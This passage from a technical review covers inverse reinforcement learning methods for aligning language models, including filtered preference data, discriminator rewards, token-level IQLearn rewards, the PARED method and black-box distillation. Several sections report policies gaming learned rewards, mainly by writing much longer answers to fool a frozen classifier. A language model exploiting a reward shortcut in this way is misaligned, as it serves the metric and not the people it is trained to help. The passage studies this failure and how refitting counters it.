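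Even a correct ranking of models gives many wrong labels for individual answers, because a good model sometimes writes a bad answer. Kim and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs, discarding answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and requiring the preferred answer to be longer than the rejected one or not unusually short. A reward model trained on a question-and-answer forum also had to score the preferred answer higher.

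A reward model trained on the remaining 13,000 pairs predicted 65.2% of human choices in a separate data set. A model trained on 11,738 human comparisons had the same accuracy, and one trained on 43,835 reached 71.8%. Without filtering the pairs for phrases and length, accuracy fell to 55.5%, lower than the 59.4% from always choosing the longer answer.

Kim and colleagues argue that their reward model avoids length bias because it beats a simple rule based on length. This is weak evidence, since a model can rely heavily on length and still beat the rule by using a few other features. The filter favours longer answers, and the carefully written examples were also longer.

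### Classifiers that learn who wrote the text

Inverse reinforcement learning on text can start from a classifier, as GAIL does for robots. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) consider a classifier that takes a whole response and estimates the probability D that it is a demonstration. They use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, the same formula as the neutral reward for robots, but give it only once per response.

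A classifier trained on the obvious data, demonstrations and the model's own answers, can separate the two by features that have nothing to do with quality. The demonstrations come from a person or a stronger model, and they differ from the model's answers in many of these features, such as a favourite verb or a habit of using bullet points.

Sun and van der Schaar avoid this by leaving the demonstrations out of the classifier's training. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two models tend to produce similar text, so the differences are more likely to reflect what fine-tuning improved. The classifier can then score new answers from the fine-tuned model, in the hope that more of the same change is better. T-REX extrapolates from ranked robot runs in a similar way.

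The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to two sets of prompts, one testing helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The classifier picked the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 preferred that pick to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer in 93% of helpfulness comparisons and 68% of harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on human preferences did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so some of these wins may reflect a preference for its own style.

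### Token rewards without comparisons

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for every token. Their main method, a version of an algorithm called IQLearn, adds one term to the usual imitation loss. For each token in a demonstration, the loss is

−log π(token) + λ · [V(before) + log π(token) − γ · V(after)]².

V is the value of the unfinished text, and the expression in brackets is the token's implied reward. If a token has probability 0.5 and V falls from 2 to 1.2, the reward with γ = 1 is 2 − 0.69 − 1.2 = 0.11. The second term keeps these rewards small, and setting λ = 0 leaves only ordinary imitation.

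The method computes V from the network's raw outputs, which are converted into token probabilities. Adding the same constant to every raw output at one position doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary imitation leaves V undetermined. The extra term links V at each position to V at the next, and V is zero after the end token.

The method modestly improved results on summaries, mathematics and translation, and made the generated texts more varied. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, rose from 32.3 to 34.6. Adding newly generated text to the training data hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a language model can't learn to recover from a mistake as a robot can, because it can't take back a token.

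They also checked whether the inferred rewards reflected quality by summing them over each generated text. The totals correlated at 0.64 with ROUGE-1 for summaries and 0.43 with BLEU for translations, but only 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. Under plain imitation, all the correlations were near zero. These figures pool texts written for different prompts, so they don't show how well the reward would choose between two answers to the same prompt.

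The researchers also tried GAIL with a positive reward for each token, which led to survival bias much as it had in robots. The model often wrote summaries up to the maximum length, and the quality of the summaries fell. They note that negative rewards could instead teach the model to stop immediately. Adding the ordinary imitation loss kept the summaries at a reasonable length. GAIL was still hard to train, especially with PaLM 2, one of the two kinds of model they tested.

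### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give each response a single reward and restrict what the classifier can see. Their method, PARED, describes a response by eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, assigned by the language model Gemma 3 27B
- the shares of five topics, which a program finds automatically from the words in the texts
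- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The classifier is a logistic regression on these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. A developer can read off each term's weight, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model. Because the reward depends only on the eight features, two responses with the same feature values get the same reward, even if only one contains a false statement.

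PARED retrains the classifier each time the policy generates a new batch of answers, with half of the weight on the original data and half on recent answers and the matching demonstrations. Once the model's answers and the demonstrations have the same averages for all 44 terms, the classifier can do no better than chance. Abbeel and Ng's driving algorithm matched only the averages of the features themselves.

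Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the demonstrations, answering each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own classifier, and a single policy, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to serve both. Another language model judged the answers to 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties. "Scores only" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier.

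| Training | Qwen | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then scores only | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% |

With Qwen, PARED after fine-tuning did best. Its lead over DPO is uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and don't account for variation between training runs. DPO also trained on fixed pairs, with the demonstration as the preferred answer, while PARED kept generating new answers and trained for five times as many steps.

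The Gemma results raise a more serious doubt, because training on the two scores alone, without learning a reward from the demonstrations, worked much better than PARED. Wiliński and colleagues set out to derive a reward from demonstrations alone, but two of the eight features already contain a large model's judgement of quality, so the demonstrations determine only how to weigh that judgement against topic and length.

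With only 500 demonstrations, PARED after fine-tuning won 65.5% with Qwen, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

The same kind of reward was much less useful for selecting answers. A different model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared the highest-reward answer with another chosen at random. The highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 85.8%, because the two tests used different models and opponents.

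The classifier in the selection test could usually tell demonstrations from the model's answers. It scored a random demonstration above a random answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But part of this accuracy came from recognizing the author. When GPT-5.1 wrote both texts, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the figure fell to 68%. To choose among 16 answers by the same model, a reward has to detect smaller differences, and the 16 answers were often much alike.

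### Length with a fixed and a refitted classifier

Wiliński and colleagues also trained a policy with a classifier that they fitted once and then froze. The adult classifier had weights of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on squared length, and the children's classifier had weights of 3.75 and 0.88. If we ignore interactions between length and other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplies the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children.

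The policy learned this shortcut. It started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, and its answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 during training, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy only 8% of the time. The policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% from fine-tuning alone.

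With refitting, answers grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the classifier's accuracy ended close to chance. When the policy writes too much, length helps distinguish its text from the demonstrations, so the next fit lowers the reward for long answers. Fresh comparisons corrected the learned reward in the same way in the Atari experiments, but refitting here needed no human judgments.

Removing length from the features worked almost as well. After fine-tuning, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with refitting. Without fine-tuning first, PARED won 84.6% of the time when length was removed and 72.1% when it was included, though the researchers ran these evaluations separately. Refitting matters most when the reward contains something the policy can easily exploit.

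Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same problem with a classifier that reads the full text and has no explicit length feature. They trained smaller models on answers from GPT-5-Chat. With a frozen classifier, answers reached 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, but training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the classifier was refitted. According to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), the main difficulty is then converting the changing scores into a training signal.

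### Matching or exceeding the demonstrator

T-REX and D-REX were designed to outperform their demonstrators. Refitting the classifier works against this goal. If the demonstrations average 8 for helpfulness and the policy reaches 9, a high score becomes evidence that the policy wrote the text, so the classifier will tend to penalize high scores. A frozen classifier lets the policy surpass the demonstrations, but in the PARED experiment the policy did so by writing more.

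Shaikh and colleagues adapt a theorem from the D-REX paper to argue that DITTO can exceed its demonstrator. The trained policy π is certain to do so if

J\* − R_D > β · KL(π, π\*) − β · KL(π, ρ).

J\* is the highest possible value of the penalized objective, π\* is the policy that reaches it, R_D is the demonstrations' average reward, and ρ is the reference model. The average reward of any policy π equals J\* − β · KL(π, π\*) + β · KL(π, ρ), so the condition only restates that the policy's average reward is greater than R_D. The paper also assumes that the demonstrator has the highest expected reward of all policies, in which case no policy can do better than the demonstrator on average.

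Experiments have not settled the question either. Sun and van der Schaar report that plain fine-tuning beat GPT-4 on harmlessness, as scored by a public reward model, but GPT-4 had refused to answer some prompts. Fine-tuning did not match GPT-4 on helpfulness.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a student model with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 on the main test, and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, with GPT-4o as the judge. But before training, the student had already scored 50.0 on that test and matched GPT-5-Chat on one of the others. Tests like these are too insensitive to show that a student has surpassed its teacher.

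Wiliński and colleagues compare PARED with the original model, not with GPT-5.1. In the run that reached 85.8%, the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.008 to 0.024 on a standard measure, so closer imitation of these features doesn't explain the improvement over fine-tuning. The policy may have improved in ways the demonstrations don't show, or the judge may have favored its longer answers.

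Comparing weaker and stronger texts seems a more promising way to outperform the demonstrator, as it was for robots. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that training on preferences can improve a model even when the preferred answers are themselves weak, because the difference between the two answers shows which way to improve. Kim and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of four answers from the 30-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. The small model beat Alpaca in 54.3% of comparisons. The large model had won 48% without this selection, or 52% excluding ties.
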